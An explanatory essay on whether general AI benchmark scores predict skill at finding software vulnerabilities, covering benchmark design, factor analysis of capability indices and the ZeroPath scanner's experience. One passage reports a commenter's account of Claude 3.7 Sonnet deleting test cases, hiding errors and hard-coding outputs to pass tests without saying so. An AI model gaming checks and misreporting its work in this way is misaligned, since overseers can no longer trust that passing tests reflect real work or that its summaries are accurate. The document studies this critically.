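# Do general AI benchmark gains carry over to specialised work such as finding software vulnerabilities?

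## What benchmarks measure and what finding a vulnerability requires

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used mainly to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark results with nearly every model release, covering science questions, programming, mathematics and increasingly computer security. Many organisations that read those results want a model for one particular job. A security team, for example, may want one for vulnerability discovery. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not allow. Discovery means finding such a flaw without being told what or where it is. If a new model scores higher than the team's current one, should the team expect to find more flaws?

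Benchmark gains should sometimes carry over to a security team's work, depending on how much of that work the benchmark tests. Most security benchmarks test less of it than their names suggest.

### How a score comes about

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides a test into tasks, trials and graders. A task is one problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) judges the attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, each task is a bug report from a public Python project. The grader runs the project's own tests on the model's repair, which succeeds if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still do. The score is the share of tasks that pass. An aggregate score combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

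Models give different answers on different runs, so the scoring rule can change the score considerably. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) ran their system for finding security flaws five times on each of eight known flaws. It scored 68% for a single run, 75% if one success in five runs was enough, and 50% if all five had to succeed.

A benchmark score also depends on the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, context and control software that lets a model act as an agent by reading files, running commands and deciding what to do next. (An "evaluation harness" is different software, which hands out tasks and collects grades.) *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) gives results on VulnBench 2.0, a benchmark from Snyk, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Replacing the built-in security-review prompt with a different one raised the number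 of known vulnerabilities that the agent matched from 83 to 93 of 105, at about two thirds of the cost. Switching from Claude Sonnet 5 to Claude Opus 5 in an unchanged harness gained 14 vulnerabilities and lost 2. The prompt comparison rests on a single run, but the two effects look similar in size.

Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and budget to get a model's best performance. A score understates what the model can do if testers do too little elicitation, and overstates it if they do too much on the same tasks that produce the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI-testing bodies, counts the second error among the most common and consequential mistakes.

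An internal evaluation is a test that an organisation builds from its own work and usually keeps private. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and says that teams with such a test can move to a new model in days, while others need weeks. (Anthropic sells the models, so it gains from quick upgrades.) The main advantage over a public benchmark is what NAAIMES calls external validity, meaning that results under test conditions also hold in real use. The disadvantages are that outsiders cannot check the result and that someone has to build the test, whereas public benchmarks are ready-made. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards institute, recommends automated benchmarks especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective.

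### One missing check, from code to CVE

A hypothetical web application lets small firms send invoices. The code for the page that displays an invoice checks that the visitor is logged in, looks up the requested invoice, and returns it. It doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the visitor's firm, so any customer can read every other customer's invoices.

Security engineers call this broken access control, and it is one of the most common serious flaws. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) notes that missing authorization rose from ninth to fourth place in the 2025 ranking of software weaknesses by MITRE, a US non-profit. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, ranks broken access control first among web risks.

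Suppose an outside researcher notices the missing line. She writes to the maker of the application and explains which page is at fault, what the code fails to check and what a customer can see as a result. She may attach a proof of concept, an input or script that triggers the flaw to show it is real. Someone at the company then triages the report, which means checking the flaw, ranking it against others and assigning it to be fixed. The fix adds one condition to the database lookup.

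If the application is a product that other firms can obtain, the flaw should also get an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to assign a number to the authorised organisation whose remit fits best, often the supplier itself. That organisation decides whether a vulnerability exists. Once it makes the number public, it has 72 hours to publish a record that names at least one affected product and the type of weakness. The number identifies the flaw, so it can be assigned before anyone has fixed it.

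The official definition of a vulnerability in those rules covers violations of "an explicit or implicit security policy", so the rule that the invoice page breaks need not be written down. Under the same rules, flaws in software that was never publicly available should not receive CVE numbers, so a bank can find and fix hundreds of flaws in its in-house systems without adding one to the catalogue. Many public benchmarks take their tasks from that catalogue, so those tasks involve flaws in publicly available software rather than in-house systems.

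### Three hard parts of an audit

Dean Valentine co-founded ZeroPath, a company that sells an AI code scanner. In *On Recent AI Model Progress*, Valentine (2025) named three things that make it hard for a language model to audit an application. The model has to navigate a repository (all of a project's code) too large to read at once. It has to infer what the application should forbid. Then it has to understand the code well enough to find where the application fails to forbid it.

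The invoice page shows all three. Its faulty lookup is only a few lines long, but the auditor does not know where it is. Duarte and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, collected 30 real access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications. The median application had 151,000 lines of server code and 220 routes (addresses to which the application responds, such as the invoice page), and the largest had 999 routes. An agent told to audit each application without further direction found 3 of the 30 flaws. It was allowed 200 turns but used 59 on average, and it ended 24 of the 30 runs by declaring itself finished. The same model found 19 flaws in a harness that first listed the routes and then had the model examine them one at a time. The model was MiniMax-2.5, whose weights anyone can download, and a stronger model might need less direction. Still, a test on a short piece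 of code cannot show whether an agent will stop early with most of an application unread.

The need for inference is harder to see, because nothing in the invoice code is wrong in itself. The same lines would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. This is why static analysers, programs that scan code against rules written in advance, do badly here. Duarte and colleagues ran two common ones, CodeQL and Semgrep. Semgrep alone produced 6,398 findings on the 30 vulnerable versions, but neither tool reported any of the 30 flaws. Other kinds of flaw need much less inference, such as a program writing outside its own memory, which is a fault whatever the program is for.

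Even an auditor who has the right rule in mind has to show that nothing in the whole application enforces it. One line of code is not enough to show this, because a shared component that runs before the invoice page may already limit each customer to their own records. The harness of Duarte and colleagues missed 11 flaws. In 3 cases the route never made it onto the list, and in the other 8 the model examined the right route but drew the wrong conclusion. Judgement was therefore the larger obstacle once the harness had taken over most of the navigation. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a quite different task, in which agents had to construct inputs that drive a C or C++ program to a chosen point in its code. The agents failed more often at working out the conditions that the input must satisfy than at finding the way through the code.

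### Discovery and exploit development

Discovery ends with a report that a maintainer can confirm. Exploit development starts from a known flaw and turns it into a working attack, which takes very little extra work for the invoice page but can take a great deal for a web browser.

Early in 2026, Anthropic worked with Mozilla, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser within two weeks. Anthropic then gave the model the vulnerabilities it had found and asked it to write exploits for them. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits, which worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. A month later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits.

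A team that wants to repair its own code mainly needs to find the flaws in it. The jump from 2 to 181 is a large gain in the other skill, on flaws that a model had already found, so by itself it gives the team little reason to expect that more flaws will be found.

### The ladder of security tests

Public security tests differ in how much of an audit the model must do. The table shows how each kind of test would present the invoice flaw, from narrowest to widest.

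| Kind of test | What the model would receive | What counts as success | Hard parts left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated function | The one function that returns an invoice | The right label, vulnerable or safe | Navigation and most of the inference; the search for the failure shrinks to a few lines |
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | A small practice application with a planted flaw and a stated goal | A secret string that the solver can reach only through the flaw | Navigation and most of the inference |
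| Reproduction | The real application and a description of the flaw | A proof of concept that works on the vulnerable version and fails on the fixed one | Inference and often part of the navigation |
| Open-ended audit | The real application and no hint | Reports that survive a check | None |

PrimeVul is a large collection of labelled functions for the first kind of test. A model given only the invoice function cannot determine whether invoices are private in this application or whether other code restricts access to them, so any confident label is a guess. Collections of public code also risk contamination, which means that a model's training data may include a test's answers or close copies of them.

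Benchmarks such as Cybench and NYU CTF Bench reuse capture-the-flag puzzles from security competitions for people. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEC-bench Pro* that the targets are often small or deliberately vulnerable. Valentine put the typical web application in such tests at under a thousand lines. The solver also knows from the start that there is a flaw, whereas an auditor of real code does not. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) add in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* that these benchmarks score the exploitation of a planted challenge, not discovery in a real repository. A good result may therefore reflect skill at exploitation, which defenders need less than skill at discovery.

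Reproduction tests return to software of realistic size. On the best known, CyberGym, the leading models are close to saturation, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates models. According to Lee and colleagues, the descriptions and crash records supplied in such benchmarks can name the vulnerable function, which removes much of the search. CyberGym also has a setting without the description, which is much closer to an open search. An agent that finds a different but real flaw in the same program scores nothing. Lee and colleagues also warn that a grader can reject a valid proof of concept if it reaches the right flaw by a path that the original fix did not cover.

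Only the open-ended audit covers the whole job, and it is the hardest to grade because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real application. Duarte and colleagues avoided this problem by testing for one disclosed flaw at a time. They also ran each tool on the repaired version and withdrew credit if it still reported the flaw, which reduced their own result from 19 to 17.

### Recall and precision

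Suppose the invoice application contains 10 real flaws and the team's current model reports 12, of which 6 are real. Recall is the share of the real flaws that a system finds, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The miss rate is the remaining 40%. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, here 6 of 12, or 50%. The 6 incorrect reports are false positives.

If a new model files 40 reports and 8 are correct, recall rises to 80% and precision falls to 20%. At half an hour per report, triage takes 6 hours for the old model and 20 for the new one, so the team spends 14 more hours to find two more flaws. That is worthwhile if one of them exposes every customer's invoices, but not if both are trivial. A benchmark that reports only recall will rank the new model higher in either case. In the test by Duarte and colleagues, recall was 63% and precision was 51%, or about one wrong report for every correct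 one.

The 10 in this example is invented, and nobody has that number for real software. Shi and colleagues therefore object to recall as a measure of discovery, because in practice it is measured against flaws that somebody has already found. Galea Curmi and Wilde, who ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on a production system, used a false-report rate instead. They took the reports that each model kept after reviewing its own work, and counted the share that was wrong, stayed unresolved or could not be put through a proof. With 8 confirmed reports, 3 wrong ones and 1 unresolved, the rate is 4 in 12. A team can calculate this rate from its own triage records, but a model that reports very little can score well and still miss most of the flaws.

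## Overall capability scores and how well they predict one skill

When a new model comes out, a security team has no triage records for it, but it does have the developer's benchmark results and often an aggregate score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index maintained by the research group Epoch AI. How well the index predicts a single skill depends on which benchmarks it includes and how closely different skills rise together across models.

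### How the index works

A plain average of benchmark scores would be unfair, because developers test different models on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a solution from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. (Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, paid for the work and employs two of the five researchers.) Their method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The score to expect is then

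expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score climbs as capability increases.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A model's expected score depends on the slope multiplied by the difference between the model's index and the benchmark's difficulty. Raising the index from 145 to 150 therefore raises the expected score from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML. Between 170 and 175, the expected score on ARC-AGI rises only from 99.4% to 99.8%, because the benchmark is saturated.

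A program estimates C, D and α together by searching for the values that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI currently sets it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

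The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to be included. If testers ran a model at several settings, the index uses only its best result on each benchmark, so the model may perform worse at a cheaper setting than the index suggests. Epoch AI warns that developers can inflate a model's index score by optimising for particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model can have a low index score but be very capable in its own field.

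Still, combining benchmarks seems to help with prediction. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with "time horizons" from the evaluator METR, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take people. The capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average would.

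Only two of the index's 59 benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench, appear from their names to be about security. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber version with 34 additional security benchmarks. A higher score on the general index is therefore a reason to expect better vulnerability discovery only if models that improve on the other 57 benchmarks also tend to get better at finding vulnerabilities.

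### One large factor and a small second one

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was about 0.7.

Factor analysis uses the correlations between benchmarks to work out how few hidden quantities, called factors, could produce them. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with a factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Squaring 0.76 gives 0.58, so every benchmark shared more than half its variance with that factor.

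*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, August 2026) reported a similar figure for 12 benchmarks. Zhu used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, and the first component captured 79.4%. The sample was 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Both studies took their scores from the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so the second only partly confirms the first.

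*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captures only about half the variance in Epoch AI's data, perhaps because the benchmarks are more varied and include video and computer use. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores. A second, much smaller component has its largest positive weights on simulated office work and computer use, and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. Ho and colleagues describe it as strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that rank highest on it are all versions of Claude.

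This second component is barely larger than random data would produce, but there is other evidence for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used versions of the index restricted to one field and also found that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general index implied, though the gap in mathematics had shrunk to under one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

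A large first factor also may not be an ability in the ordinary sense. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard mostly reflected model size. Larger models scored higher on every test, so the scores were correlated.

### Zhu's two tests of economic benchmarks

Zhu asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that general benchmarks don't. Security teams have a similar question about their own tests. Four of the 12 benchmarks counted as economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (tasks that need software tools). The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, physics, long documents, instruction following and a harder set of command-line tasks.

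The leaderboard listed 548 configurations on 6 July 2026. Of these, 421 had enough scores to enter the study, and the main tests use the 96 that had all 12 scores. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. The second hypothesis, which concerns release dates, has two parts, and the table lists them separately.

| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first factor carries more than 50% of the variance that benchmarks share | 74.5% | Supported |
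| Release date explains at least 30% of the variation in that factor, and more than in any other factor | 50.5%, the highest | Supported |
| Removing the date trend lowers the first factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Narrowly missed |
| With the date trend removed, the economic benchmarks form their own factor | Only one factor remains | Not supported |
| Several factors predict an unseen economic score better than one average does | Squared error falls by 0.037 | Supported for linear methods |

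The result on the third line is weak evidence either way, because the uncertainty ranges from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the fall was 24.1 points.

The fourth line is the structural test, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than 95% of the factors that random data of the same size would produce. After Zhu removed the date trend, only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. They did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, but the test does not support keeping three.

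Zhu hid one of four economic benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their plain average or three factors. Zhu recalculated the factors in each round without the models whose scores were to be predicted, so that no information could leak. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was clear for three of the four benchmarks and uncertain for τ²-Bench. However, methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, predicted better with the plain average.

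The two tests give different results partly because they need different amounts of evidence. With 96 configurations, a second factor has to be fairly large to be distinguished from chance, but a small gain in prediction can be detected if it is consistent. Zhu also found that using three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, on average by slightly more than for the paid-work benchmark. The plain average therefore loses some information about nearly every benchmark, so the better prediction for paid work is not evidence of a separate ability.

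The 77% probably overstates how useful a general score could be to a security team. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, and Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four. A general set of benchmarks includes almost nothing closely related to vulnerability discovery. Both tests also use only leaderboard scores, so neither shows how well those scores predict performance at an actual job.

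Zhu advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time, because a ranking of models released months apart is largely a ranking by date. But general scores may be least informative for that comparison. Even with three factors, the typical prediction error was 0.43 standard deviations of the hidden score. That is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models on a leaderboard, but it may be larger than the gap between two leading models from the same month.

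### Why the correlation weakens among the newest models

Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. Suppose that general ability and skill at vulnerability discovery have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, and measure both in standard deviations of that whole population. Skill is then 0.9 times general ability plus a residual, the part that general ability does not explain. The residual has a variance of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, and a standard deviation of about 0.44. (This is close to the error that Zhu measured.)

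If general ability varies only 0.3 as much among frontier models, the most capable ones available, as it does among all models, it contributes 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, to the spread in skill, while the residual still contributes 0.44. The total spread is then the square root of 0.27² + 0.19, or about 0.51, and the correlation is 0.27 / 0.51, or about 0.53. General ability therefore explains only 28% of the variation in skill among frontier models, compared with 81% among all models, even though the relationship between general ability and skill is the same in both groups.

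The calculation assumes that frontier models scatter around the trend as widely as the others do. If their scatter also shrank to 0.3 of its original size, the correlation would stay at 0.9. The assumption fails for scores near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to scatter, and Epoch AI's statistical model accounts for this. Frontier models could also scatter more widely than the others if developers increasingly specialise.

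The 0.3 figure is only an example, but frontier models do have similar scores. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's original scale, where Claude 2.0 scored 1.40 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. At the rate they estimated, 0.2 units is four to five months of progress.

Scores on different tests correlate very strongly when the models compared differ widely, because such models will rank in the same order on almost any test. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, found a median correlation of 0.916 between scores on the 56 subjects they used from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Their 4,272 models were mostly small community variants, but ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from 2019 to 2025.

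There is little direct evidence about the newest models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks for models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. The first group had eight models and the second had four, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten recent models a set of visual pattern puzzles. Their scores correlated at only 0.09 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, but ten models is also a small sample.

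### Broad trends and single releases

Using the same invented numbers, suppose two models differ in general ability by one standard deviation of the whole population, and their residuals are independent and normally distributed. The more capable model then has about a 93% chance of being better at vulnerability discovery, which falls to about 67% if the gap is 0.3 of a standard deviation. A team planning two years ahead can therefore reasonably expect large general gains to reach its own field. Choosing between this month's releases by general score is less reliable, since with a gap of 0.3 the higher-scoring model would be the wrong choice about one time in three. Two leading models that roughly tie on the index can still differ clearly at real work.

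How far the long-run expectation holds depends on why skills rise together, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so any real improvement helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers invest in each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. In that world, vulnerability discovery would keep pace with the index only while developers invested in it or in a closely related skill.

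A model family may also keep doing better or worse at a skill than its general scores predict. Most generations of Claude were better at software engineering than the general index predicted. If vulnerability discovery follows the same pattern, a team that upgrades within one family should get fewer surprises than a team that switches developers. But Claude's shrinking gap in mathematics suggests that a developer can change such a pattern within a few releases.

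## ZeroPath, 2024 to 2026: benchmark gains that did not show up, and then did

In March 2025, Valentine reported that the AI models released since the previous summer had barely improved ZeroPath's scanner, despite scoring much higher on benchmarks. The essay spread when Valentine reposted it on LessWrong, a discussion forum, under the title "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit". Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, thought it deserved more attention because it came from an optimist. The LessWrong comments, which include replies from employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from another security practitioner, are at least as informative as the essay.

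### What changed with each model

Valentine and three friends began work on ZeroPath in June 2024. They wanted software to take over much of the work of penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the flaws. *ZeroPath*, a 2026 outside profile of the company, describes a scanner that combines language models with syntax trees, which are maps of a program's structure that ordinary software can produce without AI. The language model finds vulnerabilities itself rather than sorting the findings of an older rule-based scanner.

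In its first three months the company moved parts of the scanner from OpenAI's GPT-4o to the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That switch alone began to saturate the company's internal evaluation. The scanner made fewer basic mistakes and wrote better descriptions of the flaws it found. The new model seemed to Valentine to be better at inferring the purpose of prompts, even incomplete ones.

Nothing like that happened again before March 2025. The table shows Valentine's account alongside the SWE-bench Verified scores that the models' developers published at the time. All of these models are now long out of date.

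| Model | Release | SWE-bench Verified | Effect at ZeroPath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 33% | Large gain over GPT-4o |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated (users called it "3.6") | October 2024 | 49% | Minor gain |
| OpenAI o1 and o3-mini | December 2024 and January 2025 | 49% each | No gain; worse than "3.6" as the main model |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 62% | Even smaller gain than from "3.6" |

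Claude's benchmark score nearly doubled in eight months, but the scanner gained little from the newer versions. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are a weaker example of the same mismatch. They were far better than GPT-4o at mathematics, but on SWE-bench Verified they only matched the Claude model that ZeroPath already had, so anyone going by that benchmark would have expected no gain from them. A commenter in the thread made roughly this point, saying that Anthropic's models were generally better at real programming and at acting as agents, and that the benchmarks mostly showed it.

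Valentine did not publish the internal evaluation's scores, the number of flaws it contained, or how ZeroPath graded the answers, so it is hard to know how small a "minor" gain was. An early version of the essay left out the gain from Claude 3.7. Valentine added it after the first comments, explaining that the original wording had exaggerated the difficulties. ZeroPath had not tried GPT-4.5, because it was too expensive to deploy.

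The essay also offered as evidence that most of the startup founders Valentine had spoken to reported the same thing in their own fields. That carries some weight, but other people had the opposite experience. A commenter at a market research and consulting firm wrote that within about six months AI tools had gone from being the subject of a one-hour training session to being able to automate around half of the firm's work.

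Valentine was nervous about publishing because a scanner that does not improve with better models may look badly built. But a company that sells a scanner benefits if customers believe that a new model is not enough by itself. Valentine wrote that ordinary engineering had improved the scanner a lot since August 2024.

### Cheating and contamination

Valentine considered three explanations. The first was that AI developers cheat by training their models on the test answers. They have strong motives, since high scores attract investors and staff, and Valentine argued that no court had ever punished a company for doing it. Nearly every benchmark in OpenAI's and Anthropic's release announcements had a public test set. Valentine still guessed that cheating was only part of the explanation.

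The thread contains fairly good evidence against cheating as the main cause. Kagi, a company that sells a subscription search engine, tests language models on questions that it keeps off the internet. One sample question gives a chess position as a line of text and asks which square the black king is on. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44%. If the public gains had come only from memorised answers, the newer model should not have done better on Kagi's questions. (The test is small, though. A commenter worked out that it had at least 62 questions, and with 62 questions the gap between the two models is only six.)

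An OpenAI employee who ran evaluations pointed to recent mathematics and programming contests, where models had also improved greatly. Many of those problems were too new for the models to have seen the answers in training.

Kagi's results also show that keeping the questions private does not make a test relevant to security work. GPT-4o scored 48%, slightly above the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but ZeroPath's largest gain had come from replacing GPT-4o with an even earlier version of Claude. Among the non-reasoning models the commenter listed, GPT-4.5 scored highest, at 69%, but ZeroPath had not tried it.

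An employee of Google DeepMind replied that the company takes cheating very seriously and has several safeguards to keep test data out of training. These can fail because papers and blog posts sometimes quote benchmark questions without marking them. The employee did not work directly on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but had looked into an earlier accusation of contamination. That accusation arose from a canary string, a unique piece of text that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can filter them out. After reading the internal documentation and talking to the lead engineer, the employee was confident that any contamination was unintentional. The employee is an interested party, but did admit that some benchmarks may be contaminated.

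### Goodhart's law

The same employee also admitted that Google DeepMind does "hill climb" on well-known benchmarks, which means making changes, measuring the score and keeping whatever raises it. The employee thought this had probably led to some overfitting, and not only at Google DeepMind. Benchmarks had once predicted usefulness reasonably well, the employee said, but now mostly did not, "presumably because of Goodhart reasons".

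Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people start to optimise it. A benchmark score depends partly on general ability and partly on features of the test, such as its format and the kinds of question it uses most. Differences between models' scores mostly reflect ability until developers start aiming for higher scores. Developers will then take the easiest gains available, which may not improve performance on other tasks.

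Valentine illustrated this with Raven's matrices, a pattern-based intelligence test. A person's score gives some indication of how they will do at work, partly because people do not usually train for the test and the human brain did not evolve to do well on it. Developers, in contrast, build AI models with benchmark scores in mind.

A developer can raise a model's published benchmark score just by choosing which version to release. Suppose it trains 20 equally able versions, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points because each happens to suit slightly different questions. The highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, about 3.7 points above the true level, even if no answers have leaked. This advantage disappears on a fresh set of questions.

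Optimising for a test can also produce real skill that is limited to similar tasks. One commenter suggested that extra training on a type of task works so well that models really do get good at whatever has a public benchmark. Another thought developers were probably investing much less in security than in programming, because security was less commercially interesting and more open to misuse. The same commenter thought most of the previous year's progress had come from the later stages of training, which often target particular fields. If so, ZeroPath was working in a field that developers had mostly neglected, which would fit Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

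The OpenAI employee who objected to the essay argued that Valentine had written "bullshit" but meant "narrow". The employee said the gains in mathematics and tightly defined programming were large and well documented, while the evidence for gains on broader tasks was weaker, and called how far the narrow gains would generalise a very important question. That is a considerable concession from someone whose job was to measure the gains, and people who read the essay as an I-told-you-so tend to miss how much the two sides agreed on the facts.

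Models can also learn during training to exploit a measure. A commenter who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for programming complained that it often deleted test cases, hid errors or replaced a function with a constant to make it faster, and did not mention any of this in its summaries. A model that does this can pass automated tests without doing the job they are supposed to check.

### Tests that leave out the hard part

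Valentine's second explanation was that many benchmarks may have measured usefulness poorly even before anyone optimised for them. Most resembled exams, with self-contained puzzles that a model could read and solve within a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Auditing a large application takes much longer, and the auditor has to remember what earlier files contained. Language models could keep such information only by writing notes to themselves.

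One commenter cited METR's time horizons, which are based on longer tasks than exam questions, as evidence against cheating. Valentine doubted that these tasks tested memory much better than exam questions do. A task can take a person an hour and still need very little background, such as writing a decoder for a file format from a few example files. Fixing a fault in a large software project can also take an hour, but only for an engineer who already knows the project. Valentine suspected that METR's tasks were mostly of the first type, but based this on METR's published examples without reading its full paper.

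As a better test, Valentine proposed Claude Plays Pokémon, a public experiment in which Claude tries to complete a long video game. It requires the model to recall what it learned half an hour earlier. Commenters soon pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had got much further in the game than earlier versions. So the test that Valentine trusted most had also shown a large gain from a model that barely helped the scanner. (Another commenter warned that the results depended heavily on the harness and on how much of the game's published walkthroughs the model had memorised.)

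This does not refute the second explanation, but it makes that explanation harder to act on. A long task that needs memory, such as a video game, is closer to an audit than an exam question is, but playing a video game involves nothing like working out who should be allowed to read an invoice.

### Why models report problems that are not there

Valentine's third explanation was that the models were capable enough but did not do what ZeroPath needed. Security engineers at large companies have more alerts than they can handle, so they want to hear about a flaw only if it affects a running service, preferably one that attackers can reach from the internet. ZeroPath put these criteria in its prompts, but the models followed them only some of the time.

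Valentine's example was a program that builds a database query by joining pieces of text. An attacker who controls one of the pieces can change what the query does, which is a serious and very common flaw. The code is harmless if all the pieces come from the program itself, but nearly every public model reported such code as "dangerous", even after reading a full description of what the customer wanted.

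Valentine suspected that training was responsible. Developers train chat models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and the people judging usually have no time to check whether an answer is right. An answer that lists several possible problems sounds more expert than "this code looks fine", so a model trained this way would learn to raise possible problems whether or not they are real. This is a small nuisance in a conversation, where the user can ask a follow-up question, but in a scanner the answer goes to another program, which may pass a guess along as a finding.

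A hypothetical example shows how this could hide a real improvement. Suppose a scanner examines 2,000 pieces of code, of which 10 contain a flaw. The old model reports 80% of the flawed pieces and 5% of the sound ones, or 8 real flaws and about 100 false positives. A new model that catches 90% of the flaws but still reports 5% of the sound pieces finds 9 real flaws, again with about 100 false positives. Precision rises only from 7% to 8%, which an engineer reading the reports would hardly notice. If the new model still caught only 80% of the flaws but reported just 1% of the sound pieces, precision would be 29%.

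Valentine's main evidence for the training explanation was that the models often labelled these findings as "potential" and unvalidated, which suggested they were not confusing guesses with confirmed flaws. But a model that sees only part of the program may be unable to tell where a piece of text comes from, in which case "potential" is the correct label. Nobody in the thread had tested one explanation against the other, and one commenter who agreed with Valentine asked for a proper evaluation of this point.

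Several people had found partial remedies. One told the model to list every mistake and then decide which were worth mentioning. Another got good results by instructing the model to "give up" under certain conditions. A practitioner working on the same security problem as ZeroPath used the strictest method, which required the model to name a file and a line and supply an input that would trigger the flaw. A separate program then ran the input and recorded whether execution reached that line. The model cannot fake this result, although reaching the line does not prove that the flaw is real. All these remedies are changes to the harness, so developers did not have to wait for better models to reduce the problem.

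### The internal evaluation and the harness

Some commenters doubted that the newer models had failed, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have nearly saturated ZeroPath's internal evaluation in 2024, leaving later models little room to improve. One commenter asked what percentage the models were scoring and whether ZeroPath had made the test harder since. ZeroPath had not published the scores, so nobody outside the company could tell whether saturation explained the results.

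Saturation probably isn't the whole explanation, because Valentine also reported that new models had not helped ZeroPath's developers find new bugs, a task with no maximum score. He wrote that the scanner levelled off below the standard of a human professional and made errors that a professional would not. But these were impressions, which could easily miss a gain of 10% or 20%.

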